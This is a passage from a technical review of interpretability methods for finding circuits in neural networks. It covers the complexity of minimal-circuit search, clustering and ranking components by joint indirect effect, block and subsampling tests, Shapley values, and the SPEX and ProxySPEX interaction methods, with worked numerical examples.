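Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is manageable. If a researcher removes the neurons one at a time, in any order, the circuit must go from working to failing at some step, because the full network works and the empty one presumably doesn't. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal, and the neuron removed at that step is the breaking point. The researcher can find the step without trying them all by testing the halfway point, keeping whichever half begins with a working circuit and ends with a broken one, and repeating. With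 144 components, this takes eight tests.

The circuit found this way may be much larger than necessary. In the four-component example with an allowed loss of 0.10, a search that removes components one at a time, starting with a, stops at once and returns the whole network, because removing a alone gives a loss of 0.30. The circuit {b, c} would have been enough. The order of removal matters, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights or gradients to steer the algorithm towards smaller circuits. They think existing methods that prune one component at a time often find quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why the results can be useful and still contain superfluous parts.

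Checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any k components from a set H of suspects is also manageable when H is small. The problem is hard in general but fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H, because the number of subsets to test depends only on that size. Testing every subset of a 26-head circuit would take about 67 million runs per prompt, or 19 hours at 1,000 runs a second, however many heads the rest of the model has. This search could reveal backup heads within the circuit, but not outside it.

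### What worst-case results imply for trained networks

All the hardness results concern the worst case, meaning that under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm gives the right answer for every possible network. Some networks may be easy, and training might tend to produce easy ones. The acquaintance network was never trained on data, and its difficulty comes entirely from the clique problem built into it. The results also describe how running time grows with network size, so they don't establish that finding a particular circuit in GPT-2 small is infeasible.

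Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite experiments in which circuit-finding methods disagreed with each other or produced unfaithful circuits. These failures could mean that the problems are hard, but crude methods would be expected to fail in the same ways on easy problems. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need trained networks in which they already knew the best circuit, so that they could measure how the computation needed to find it grows with network size.

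The results also transfer only partly to transformers. They bear on searches over the neurons in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons, but Adolfi and colleagues didn't analyse attention heads as components. There is reason to doubt that a fast method can find the smallest circuit in every network, but one can work well on some family of trained networks without contradicting the theory.

### When several groups pass

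Exhaustive search can also show how many other groups would have done just as well. In the four-component example, these groups keep the output within ε of its normal value when everything outside them is replaced:

| ε | Groups that pass | Passing groups that contain no smaller passing group | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} | both, with three members |
| 0.10 | 4 | {b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} | {b, c} |
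| 0.15 | 8 | {b}, {c} | both, with one member |

The smallest group is unique only at ε = 0.10, and it passes partly because the effects of a and d, which are outside the group, mostly cancel. At 0.15, either b or c is enough because each can replace the other. A method that returned only one group would not show this, and two researchers who chose slightly different tolerances could report circuits with no members in common.

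Complete enumeration has found the same problem in real but very small networks, multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are only true or false. More than one circuit reproduced the network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. The researchers also started from proposed algorithms and looked for parts of the network that might carry them out. Several algorithms matched perfectly, meaning that every patch changed the output as the algorithm predicted, and the same algorithm could match several parts of the network equally well.

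It's unclear how far this applies to language models. A Boolean function of two variables has only four possible inputs, so there are few tests that could rule out a candidate circuit. Testing on thousands of varied sentences should eliminate many more candidates. But a language model also has far more groups to eliminate, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that some redundancy would remain. Adolfi and colleagues note in their preprint that redundancy makes a sufficient circuit easier to find but less likely to be the only one.

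Researchers can't simply count the sufficient circuits in a large model, because the counting problem is intractable in general (see the table of complexity results). A circuit that passes its tests is therefore evidence that *a* sufficient group exists, but calling it *the* circuit for a behaviour requires further evidence that no others would pass.

Someone who wants a compact description that predicts the model's behaviour on certain inputs can use any group that does so, but switching the behaviour off requires disabling every such group. At ε = 0.15 in the example, that means removing both b and c. Adolfi and colleagues call a set that overlaps every sufficient circuit a necessary circuit. Removing it breaks the behaviour even in a network with many backups, but finding a small one is NP-hard, both for given inputs and for all possible inputs.

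## Forming clusters and ranking them by indirect effect

Exhaustive search is practical when there are only twenty or so candidates. Clustering can reduce thousands of components to about that many candidates without discarding any. An algorithm clusters components that behave alike, and a researcher then tests each cluster as a single component. Mueller and colleagues describe this method in their survey and note that clustering the parts of a network is an old idea, but that researchers have rarely followed it up with causal tests.

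### The procedure

1. Run the model on a dataset and record one number per token for each component. The number can be the component's activation or an estimate of how much it contributed to the output. Each component now has a vector with one entry per token.
2. Choose a measure of similarity and apply it to pairs of these vectors.
3. Run a clustering algorithm that divides the N components into K clusters.
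4. For each cluster S, replace the activations of all its members in the same run and measure the joint indirect effect v(S), averaged over many prompts.
5. Sort the clusters by v(S). Look at which texts activate the members of the top clusters, and test those clusters again on new prompts.

Step 4 takes K tests, one per cluster, whereas testing every group takes 2ᴺ − 1. If a researcher sorts the 144 heads of GPT-2 small into 20 clusters, testing the clusters on 3,000 prompts takes one minute at 1,000 forward passes per second. Testing all pairs of heads on the same prompts takes 8.6 hours.

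Forming the clusters takes further computation. Step 1 needs only one pass per text, because each pass produces every component's activation. Step 2 needs no passes, but the number of pairs of components to compare grows with the square of N. GPT-2 small has 42 million pairs among the 9,216 entries of its layers' output vectors, and 29 billion pairs of features if each layer has an autoencoder with 20,000 features. Some algorithms avoid comparing every pair. K-means, for example, assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.

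The method narrows the search so much because it assumes that components that matter together are also similar. If that's false, the clusters are no better than arbitrary groups. If the 144 heads were split at random into 24 clusters of six, a given pair would share a cluster 3.5% of the time, and a given trio 0.1% of the time. Whether the method groups the right heads together therefore depends almost entirely on the similarity measure.

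### Clustering the four components

Suppose that the components a, b, c and d from the earlier example have these activations on four prompts (the numbers are again invented):

| Component | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The correlation is 0.95 between a and d and also between b and c. All other correlations are between -0.32 and 0.32, so the algorithm forms the clusters {a, d} and {b, c}. Their joint effects are 0.10 and 0.60, so the algorithm finds the best pair, {b, c}, with two tests. It groups b and c even though their separate effects are small, because correlation ignores scale.

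Suppose instead that b's activations resembled a's, and c's resembled d's. The clusters would be {a, b} and {c, d}, with effects of 0.35 and −0.15. The ranking would put {a, b} first, and the researcher might stop there without ever replacing b and c together.

Replacing all four components together would reveal the problem. The effect is 0.70, but the effects of the two clusters add up to only 0.20. The missing 0.50 must come from interactions between components in different clusters. With {a, d} and {b, c}, the effects add up to the full 0.70. This check takes one extra test for any clustering. However, positive and negative interactions can offset each other, and the gap doesn't show which components are responsible.

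### Choosing a measure of similarity

The simplest way to form clusters is to correlate activations. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) did this in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* for the neurons of two older language models, BERT-base (9,984 neurons by their count) and XLNet-base. They recorded each neuron's activations over about 44,000 tokens and defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r|, where r is their correlation. They then used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters.

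The absolute value matters because the sign of a neuron's activation is often arbitrary. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) compared neurons across separately trained translation models. One neuron in an English–Arabic model tracked verb tense. The most similar neuron in an English–French model had a correlation of −0.69 with it, so it carried much of the same information with the sign reversed. Two such neurons in one model could push the output in the same direction if later layers gave them weights of opposite sign.

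To test how redundant their clusters were, Dalvi and colleagues kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained classifiers on those neurons for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. They could drop 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without losing accuracy. Mueller and colleagues describe this as ablation and as causal evidence that redundancy is common. But Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons only from the classifiers' input and left the language model itself intact. Their result shows that the remaining neurons contain the information the classifiers need, but it doesn't show that BERT could work without the others.

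The clusters were also quite loose. At the threshold that produced the 85% figure, two neurons with a correlation of only about 0.3 could share a cluster, which means that one accounts for 9% of the other's variance. Perhaps a random 15% of the neurons would have done nearly as well.

Similar activations are a reasonable sign of redundancy but a poor sign of synergy. The steering heads and the copying heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit do different jobs, so there is little reason to expect their activations to match. Redundant components can also have dissimilar activations, as some of that model's backup heads do. When Dalvi and colleagues used a stricter threshold, about 95% of the clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring layers. A circuit spread across the network would therefore mostly be split into separate clusters.

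Another option is to compare components by their effect on the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called CODEC in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They worked mainly with ResNet-50, an image classifier whose components are channels, each of which detects one pattern at every location in an image. For 50,000 images, they used gradients to estimate how much each channel contributed to the score of the model's top-ranked class. A channel can be very active and still contribute nothing, for instance if it responds to something in the background that later layers don't use.

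They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions to produce a list of modes, which are weighted combinations of channels that tend to contribute together. Modes serve the same purpose as clusters, except that a channel can belong to several modes with different weights. For the class "black widow", they took the two modes most correlated with the class and ablated 2% of the channels. The model largely lost the ability to recognise black widows, while its accuracy on other classes barely changed.

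Melander and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on activations, so their study directly compares the two measures. Modes built from contributions matched image classes more closely, especially in the middle layers, and eliminating a class required ablating fewer channels. Contributions also did better in a vision transformer, although ablation was less effective there than in ResNet-50. For language models, they analysed only how the method's computational requirements would scale.

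Contributions are also a poor way to find pure backups. A pure backup contributes nothing while the component it would replace is working, so its contribution vector is close to zero on every input. Its activations might still reveal it.

*ADAG* (2026) clusters features by both their inputs and their effects on the output, because features with similar inputs often turned out to have opposite effects. For each pair of features, it sets any negative similarity to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the input and output similarities. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the combined similarity is 0.45. If the output similarity is −0.5, the combined similarity is zero however well the inputs match, whereas an ordinary average of 0.9 and −0.5 would be 0.2.

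### Joint tests on groups of neurons

The translation study by Bau and colleagues ranks individual neurons without forming clusters, although Mueller and colleagues list it as an example of clustering. Bau and colleagues trained 18 LSTM models, which read a sentence one word at a time, on different language pairs and different parts of the training data. They scored each of the 500 neurons in the top layer of a model's encoder by how strongly it correlated with neurons in the other models, on the theory that separately trained models would all learn whatever is important.

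The neurons were ranked by their similarity to neurons in other models. Setting the 50 highest-ranked neurons to zero at once reduced the quality of an English–Spanish model's translations by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. Doing the same to the 50 lowest-ranked neurons reduced it by only 2 or 3 points. The groups were the same size, so that can't explain the difference. Similarity across models can therefore help to find important groups, but it doesn't show which neurons within one model belong together.

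In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) formed clusters of neurons and intervened on them in the image classifiers ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. They started from the output neuron for a class and worked backwards. For each neuron, they selected the 16 neurons in the previous layer with the highest gradient-based importance scores. They described each selected neuron by the image patches that activate it most and sorted the patches into types. Two neurons went into the same cluster if they shared a type of patch, so a neuron that responds to several types can belong to several clusters.

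In one late layer of ResNet-50, this produced three groups of neurons for the class "bee", which responded to pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. The petals and backgrounds seemed to cause many false positives. When Cao and colleagues masked the neurons in those groups, the model's probabilities changed drastically and it no longer predicted "bee". Masking random neurons made almost no difference.

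This is good evidence that the groups matter for those images, but the search could have missed other groups because it selects neurons by their individual importance before clustering them. In the four-component example, keeping the two components with the largest effects in either direction would leave only a and d to cluster.

NeurFlow also estimates the influence of one group on another by adding up scores for individual neurons, and Cao and colleagues tested how well such sums work. They knocked out random combinations of 1 to 50 neurons and measured how much this changed the set of patches that most activate a neuron in the next layer. For single neurons, the correlation between the score and the change was above 0.6 in every layer they tested, but it fell as the combinations grew. This fits the earlier argument about interactions and is a reason to measure a large group's effect directly.

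### Clustering data samples instead of components

The recordings from step 1 form a table with a row for each text sample and a column for each component. Clustering the columns groups the components, while clustering the rows groups samples on which the model seems to be doing similar things. Finding out which components are involved then takes further work. Two studies that Mueller and colleagues cite as precedents for cluster ranking group the rows.

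In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to break a language model's abilities down into separate skills. They took 10,000 tokens that a small model (19 million non-embedding parameters) had predicted correctly and confidently. For each token, they computed the gradient of the model's error with respect to all its parameters. If the model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions.

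Many of the 400 token clusters matched recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list, but some had no clear theme. The clusters consist of tokens, and the parameters only supply the entries of the vectors, although the survey describes this as clustering parameters. Michaud and colleagues made no interventions, and they say the clusters are examples of skills for others to study, not explanations of how the model performs them.

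In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) clustered samples using vectors computed from Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. They tried several kinds of vector, including activations, estimated indirect effects and gradients, and computed some of these for both neurons and sparse autoencoder features. Most of their experiments used 8,192 samples. With 100,000 samples there are five billion pairs, so they switched to k-means. They then searched for a circuit for each cluster by keeping the features with the largest estimated effects.

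Mueller and colleagues suggest that the components behind such a cluster can count as a coherent group because the samples in it show a coherent behaviour. But in the two examples that Marks and colleagues examine closely, the cluster mixed different mechanisms. One cluster consisted of places where the next word is "to". The model used one set of features after words like "excited", as in "They were excited to", and another after the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". Both sets influenced the output in the last layer without fully merging. A joint test of all these features would give a single number for the two mechanisms combined.

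The second stage also scores features one at a time. If b and c were features, their small individual effects could keep both out of the circuit, no matter how well the samples were clustered.

### Supernodes

People can also group components by hand. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show the features active on a prompt and how strongly each one influences the others and the output. These graphs are hard to read, so researchers combine features that seem to play the same role into a "supernode". They can then test a supernode by suppressing or amplifying all its features at once.

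Grouping features by hand worked well in an experiment by Marks and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Its circuit had 67 features, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Ablating those 55 together raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. It also lowered the share of answers that matched the person's gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% is chance.

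Marks and colleagues then ablated the 55 circuit features with the largest measured effects on predicting gender. The results were almost identical, at 88.5% and 54.3%. Similar results were likely anyway, because any two sets of 55 features chosen from the same 67 share at least 43.

Grouping by hand is slow, and two people may group the same graph differently, so several papers have tried to automate it. ADAG uses the combined similarity described above. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses fixed rules to give each feature a role and a name, and groups features that share both. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a feature that responds most strongly to "Texas" gets the name "Texas", and one that promotes the answer gets the name "Say (Austin)".

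The same paper tests its supernodes with swaps, which suppress the features related to one entity and amplify those related to another. It compares each swap with an intervention on the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels, using enough features to match the swap's total influence. If the two interventions had the same effect, the grouping would have added nothing beyond picking influential features.

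*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to form the groups. The model first groups the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally revises the result. It has instructions to leave weak or unrelated features ungrouped, and to separate features that represent a concept from those that promote the word for it and those that suppress that word. That separation should reduce cancellation within a supernode, much as ADAG's similarity measure does. But the model groups features by their descriptions, so errors in the descriptions carry over to the groups, and two features can have the same label without acting together.

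### How much of the method researchers have tried

In a survey accepted by a journal in September 2025, Mueller and colleagues wrote that ranking clusters by indirect effect "has not yet been extensively employed or explored". The table shows which parts of the method appear in the studies they cite and in two others, NeurFlow and CODEC.

| Study | What it groups | Models | Joint intervention | How it chooses the groups to test |
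|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Neurons, by rank and not in clusters | LSTM translation models | Yes | Correlation with neurons in other models |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Neurons | BERT-base, XLNet-base | Not in the clustering experiment | – |
| Michaud and colleagues | Tokens | Small Pythia model | No | – |
| Marks and colleagues | Text samples, followed by features for each cluster | Pythia-70M | On other tasks, not to rank the clusters | – |
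| Cao and colleagues | Neurons | ResNet-50, GoogLeNet | Yes | What the group responds to |
| Melander and colleagues | Channels, in overlapping modes | ResNet-50, a vision transformer | Yes | Correlation with an image class |

None of these studies measures the joint effect of every cluster and ranks the clusters by the result. The two most recent come closest, but they choose which groups to test by criteria other than joint effect, so a group with a large effect could go untested if it has no obvious meaning or correlates only weakly with a class. The survey's statement therefore still seems to hold, although someone may have carried out the full procedure in less well-known work.

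The missing step would be feasible for CODEC. Its autoencoders learn three times as many modes as there are channels, so testing every mode would take three times as many interventions as testing every channel, but it would provide information about joint effects.

### Number, size and combinations of clusters

The researcher has to choose K, the number of clusters. With K = 1, the method replaces all components at once, and with K = N it tests them one at a time. Michaud and colleagues say they had no principled way to choose K, and they plotted their results for many values. Marks and colleagues picked the value that gave the most clusters containing more than one sample. Dalvi and colleagues instead set a maximum distance, which determines K indirectly.

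Cao and colleagues used the silhouette score to sort patches into types. Each item's score is (q − p) / max(p, q), where p is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and q is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and well separated. But all of these criteria depend only on the vectors, so even a very tidy set of clusters could separate b from c.

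A researcher can avoid the choice by using agglomerative clustering. The algorithm makes N − 1 merges to join N components into one cluster, so it produces 2N − 1 clusters of various sizes, counting the single components. Testing every cluster takes 287 tests for the heads of GPT-2 small. The four-component example takes seven, one each for a, b, c, d, {a, d}, {b, c} and the whole network.

Ranking clusters by total effect also favors large ones. If 200 neurons each have an effect of 0.002 and the effects add up, their cluster scores 0.40 and outranks a pair with an effect of 0.30. Dividing by the number of members can penalize larger clusters too much. In the example, {b, c} would score 0.30 per member, the same as a alone, although its total effect is twice as large.

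It is better to compare each cluster with random groups of the same size. With 20 clusters and 100 random groups for each, this takes 2,000 extra tests, or 100 minutes with 3,000 prompts at 1,000 passes per second. The random groups should ideally come from the same layers as the cluster, since components in some layers may have larger effects. Even then, one cluster in 20 will beat 95% of its random groups by luck. The top cluster's measured effect is also likely to be too high, because chance errors in its favour helped it rank first. Retesting it on new prompts corrects for this.

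When members of a cluster have opposing effects, the effects can cancel and the ranking can miss the cluster completely. In the example, {a, d} scores only 0.10 although a has an effect of 0.30. Measuring each component separately makes it possible to split every cluster into members with positive effects and members with negative effects, but this takes N extra tests. Melander and colleagues kept only positive contributions in their analysis of modes, which prevents cancellation but leaves out the components that suppress an answer.

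The top-ranked cluster may also contain members that add nothing. If the algorithm had produced {b, c, d}, it would still have ranked ahead of a, with an effect of 0.40, and testing the groups inside it would show that {b, c} has a larger effect without d. A cluster of ten has 1,023 such groups, which take about a second per prompt to test. For a larger cluster, a researcher can run the clustering again on its members alone. Splitting a cluster can't recover a component that the algorithm put in a different one, though. Allowing clusters to overlap makes this loss less likely, because a neuron with two roles can appear in two clusters. But overlap creates more groups to test, and their effects can no longer simply be added together, because shared members would be counted twice.

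A behaviour may also depend on several clusters together. There are 2ᴷ − 1 ways to combine K clusters, so the original search problem recurs on a smaller scale. Testing every combination is feasible for 20 clusters but not for 400, although 400 clusters form only 79,800 pairs.

Testing pairs of clusters can reveal interacting components that were put in different clusters. The earlier clusters {a, b} and {c, d} have effects of 0.35 and −0.15. Replacing both gives 0.70, so their interaction is 0.70 − 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. This gives the researcher a reason to test the four pairs with one member from each cluster, which identifies b and c as partners.

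## Testing blocks and sampled subsets

Clustering needs a measure of similarity, and a poor measure puts components that matter jointly into different clusters. The alternative is to intervene on groups chosen at random or by a fixed design, then infer from the results which components or combinations matter. *A Probably Approximately Correct Analysis of Group Testing Algorithms* (2024) traces this idea to 1943, when Dorfman proposed screening US military recruits for syphilis by mixing several blood samples and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone whose blood is in the mixture.

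### Opening the strongest block first

For a network, the simplest version has three steps:

1. Shuffle the components and divide them into blocks of equal size.
2. Replace all the members of a block in the same run and record the size of the joint effect, ignoring its sign. Do this for every block.
3. Open the block with the largest effect by testing its members one at a time, then open the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out.

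Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Suppose that only one of them affects some behaviour. Finding it by testing the heads one at a time takes up to 1,024 tests. Testing blocks of 32 heads, and then each head in the block that has an effect, takes at most 64 tests. Other block sizes can take more tests. For example, blocks of 8 and blocks of 128 both take up to 136.

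The hierarchical version splits blocks repeatedly. If only one of the 1,024 heads matters, it tests both halves of the set, then both halves of whichever half has an effect, and reaches the important head after ten splits and 20 tests. It saves fewer tests as more heads matter. The table gives the most tests each method could need, assuming that all the other heads have no effect and that no effects cancel out.

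| Important heads | One at a time | Blocks of 32 | Repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 352 | 150 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 1,056 | 854 |

Real components rarely have an effect of exactly zero, so a block of many weak components can outrank a block with one strong one. Cancellation is a bigger problem, as it is for clusters. If the four-component example is divided into {a, d} and {b, c}, the search tests the members of {b, c} first and finds that each has an effect of only 0.05. It leaves {a, d} until last because d cancels most of a's effect, so with a budget of four tests it would never test a on its own.

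Testing {b, c} as a block identifies the best pair in the network, but a procedure that reports only single components discards that result. A search for groups should therefore keep the block scores.

Reshuffling the components into new blocks and testing again helps with cancellation. Two given heads out of 1,024 share a block of 32 only 3% of the time, so d is unlikely to cancel a's effect twice. But b and c also share a block only 3% of the time, and the test can detect their joint effect only when they do.

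### How blocks compared with gradients

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *AtP*, tested both kinds of block search as baselines for AtP*, a corrected form of attribution patching, which estimates every component's effect from a gradient. They wanted to find the components with the largest individual effects in models where testing each one takes too much compute. For example, a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, counting each neuron separately at each token.

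Their third baseline, Subsampling, replaces a random set of components in each test, choosing each component with the same probability p. A component's estimated effect is the average result of the tests that replace it minus the average result of the tests that don't, so each test provides information about every component. Each test can also use a different pair of prompts, whereas the block methods have to repeat all their tests for each pair.

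All three baselines assume that effects roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues work out what happens to Subsampling if components interact in pairs. On average, the estimate for component i is then

v({i}) + p × (the sum of i's interactions with all other components).

They call the second term a bias, because they want to know v({i}). For someone looking for groups, it is useful information. In the four-component example, b has a separate effect of 0.05 and an interaction of 0.50 with c, which gives:

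| Probability p | Tests that replace both b and c | Average estimate for b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.055 |
| 0.03 | 1 in 1,111 | 0.065 |
| 0.50 | 1 in 4 | 0.30 |

Kramár and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.03 because larger values did worse in early trials. Such small values make sense for estimating separate effects, but b and c still look unimportant with them. At 0.50, b and c look as important as a.

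The experiments covered four models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were either MLP neurons or the query, key, value and output vectors of attention heads (the first three determine which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them). Some tests used a single pair of prompts, such as one to name Barcelona's country and one to name Beijing's. Others used 120 pairs for the name-completion task or 100 pairs for the choice between "a" and "an". The score was the number of forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects and confirm each with its own test.

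The baselines beat testing components in random order, and the gradient estimates beat the baselines. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component on a pair of prompts. The gradient methods were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated texts, where replacing a component disturbs much more than one narrow behaviour. The comparison also gave the baselines an advantage, because Kramár and colleagues tried several block sizes, hierarchy depths and sampling settings and reported those that needed the least compute, while the gradient methods had no settings to tune.

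This is good evidence for using gradients to find individually important neurons and heads. It provides little evidence about finding groups, because the score depends only on each component's separate effect. The experiments also didn't cover whole layers, where Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to be less accurate and recommend ordinary patching. If that takes too many runs, they suggest blocks for a single pair of prompts and Subsampling for many pairs.

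They also use Subsampling to check the gradient estimates. They set aside the components that AtP* ranks highest (the top 1,024 in one example), patch random subsets of the rest, and calculate an upper limit on any effect the ranking could have missed. This can reveal a single overlooked component but probably not a pair like b and c, because the limit applies to separate effects and its calculation again assumes additivity.

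These results are from 2024, and no later study appears to rerun the three baselines on newer models. The closest is *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the attention heads behind a particular task. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of values, most of them zero, from a small number of combined measurements. The paper compares the number of evaluations this takes with greedy search, which needs N × k evaluations to pick k heads out of N, or 5,120 to pick five heads out of 1,024. But the method also relies on additivity, so it isn't designed to find heads that matter only together.

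### Shapley values

Subsampling's estimate for b depends on p, and there is no obviously correct p. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly among players, avoids the choice by averaging over groups of every size. For component i in a set N of n components, it is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups with the same size as S. The bracket is the extra effect of replacing i once the members of S are already gone. Components that never change anything get a value of zero, interchangeable components get equal values, and all the values add up to v(N).

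In the four-component example, a, b and c each have a Shapley value of 0.30 and d has −0.20, for a total of 0.70. The Shapley value splits the interaction between b and c equally between them, so each one's value is far above its separate effect of 0.05.

An exact calculation requires every possible group, so researchers estimate the values by sampling:

1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Replace them one after another in that order, without restoring any, and record how much each replacement adds to the effect.
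3. Repeat with new orders and average each component's results.

With the order a, b, c, d, the four replacements add 0.30, 0.05, 0.55 and −0.20. Component b adds 0.05 if it comes before c and 0.55 if it comes after, so its average approaches 0.30.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. A single random order would take 17,216 evaluations, so they used two shortcuts. They stopped working through an order once the network had lost so many filters that its performance was negligible. They also kept a confidence interval for each filter's value and continued sampling only the filters that they couldn't yet place inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut reduced the computation about tenfold. On a smaller network, most filters then needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 before.

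Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their importance to individual classes, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class harmed recognition of that class more than removing those with the largest individual effects, which suggests that the filters' interactions carried useful information.

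The Shapley ranking also beat neuron conductance, a gradient method that needs a similar amount of computation. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove 30 filters by Shapley value to reduce the classifier to guessing, and about twice as many by conductance. This is compatible with the results for AtP*, because Ghorbani and Zou tested a different gradient method on an image network. They also judged each ranking by the effect of removing its top filters together, whereas Kramár and colleagues judged theirs by the effect of each component separately.

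Negative values can identify components whose removal improves a network. Ghorbani and Zou took a network that classified faces by gender and removed the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on a demographically balanced set of faces. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) similarly searches language models for a small set of attention heads whose joint removal improves performance on a task. It chooses the heads on one set of data and measures the improvement on another.

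However, a Shapley value is assigned to a single component and doesn't show which other components it interacts with. Since a, b and c are tied at 0.30, a researcher who picks two of them may well choose a and b, which have a joint effect of 0.35, over b and c, which have a joint effect of 0.60. Some interactions also don't show up in the values at all. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help when both are present or both absent, and do harm when only one is present. If these are the only two neurons, each adds as much when it comes second in the order as it subtracts when it comes first, so both get a value of zero.

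### Recovering the interactions themselves

The results of tests on many groups can also be used to fit an equation. Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate sets of components and use linear regression to predict the model's output from which components were ablated. If each test in the four-component example replaces a random half of the components on average, the best linear equation has a coefficient of 0.30 for each of a, b and c. It explains 83% of the variation in the joint effect, and the remaining 17% comes from the interaction between b and c.

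Adding a term for every pair would capture the interaction, but ordinary regression needs at least as many tests as terms. With 1,024 heads, there are 523,776 pairs and 178 million triples.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the terms in advance. They use the fact that any function of groups is a sum with one term for each possible group T:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T).

The coefficient F(T) gives the size of the term, and the term's sign flips once for each member of T that S contains. There are 2ⁿ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large (sparsity) and that those involve few components (low degree). In the four-component example, six of the 16 coefficients are nonzero: the constant, one for each component, and one for {b, c}.

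The method chooses its tests so that the large coefficients can be read off:

1. Test 256 groups with a particular mathematical structure. A calculation on the results gives 256 sums, and each coefficient contributes to exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. Pick a few components and switch their state in all 256 groups, so that replaced components return to normal and normal ones are replaced. Test the groups again. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its members switched. If only b switches, the coefficient for {b, c} changes sign and the one for {a} doesn't.
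3. Repeat with other switches until the pattern of signs identifies the group behind each isolated coefficient. SPEX chooses the switches with an error-correcting code, which needs far fewer of them than switching every component in turn.
4. Subtract the identified coefficients from the other sums in which they appear. This isolates further coefficients, and the process continues.

Kang and colleagues use three sets of 256 groups, so two coefficients that share a sum in one set will probably fall in different sums in another. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 100 components to 1,000 raises it by only half. Their experiments test parts of the input, such as words, rather than parts of the network. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds the interaction between "never" and "fails", whereas methods that score words separately treat both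 as positive.

For 100 words, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a strong interaction among several words usually comes with strong terms for smaller groups of the same words. They checked this on 20 samples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one member from a group with one of the largest terms, the remaining group also had one of the largest terms more than 80% of the time.

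ProxySPEX tests random groups and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree can represent an interaction by checking whether b is missing and, if so, whether c is missing too. The method then converts the trees into coefficients F(T) and keeps the largest, typically about 200. Finally, an optimisation program finds the group with the greatest predicted effect. It can search a huge number of groups because it evaluates the equation instead of running the model.

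### An experiment on attention heads

Butler and colleagues tried ProxySPEX on the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They used 120 questions to choose heads and the other 111 to test the choice. They searched layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately; each group of three layers has 96 heads. In each search, they tested 5,000 random subsets, setting the heads outside the subset to zero and scaling up the remaining ones in the same layer to compensate. Each test took about 1.7 seconds, so a search took about two and a half hours on a single high-end GPU.

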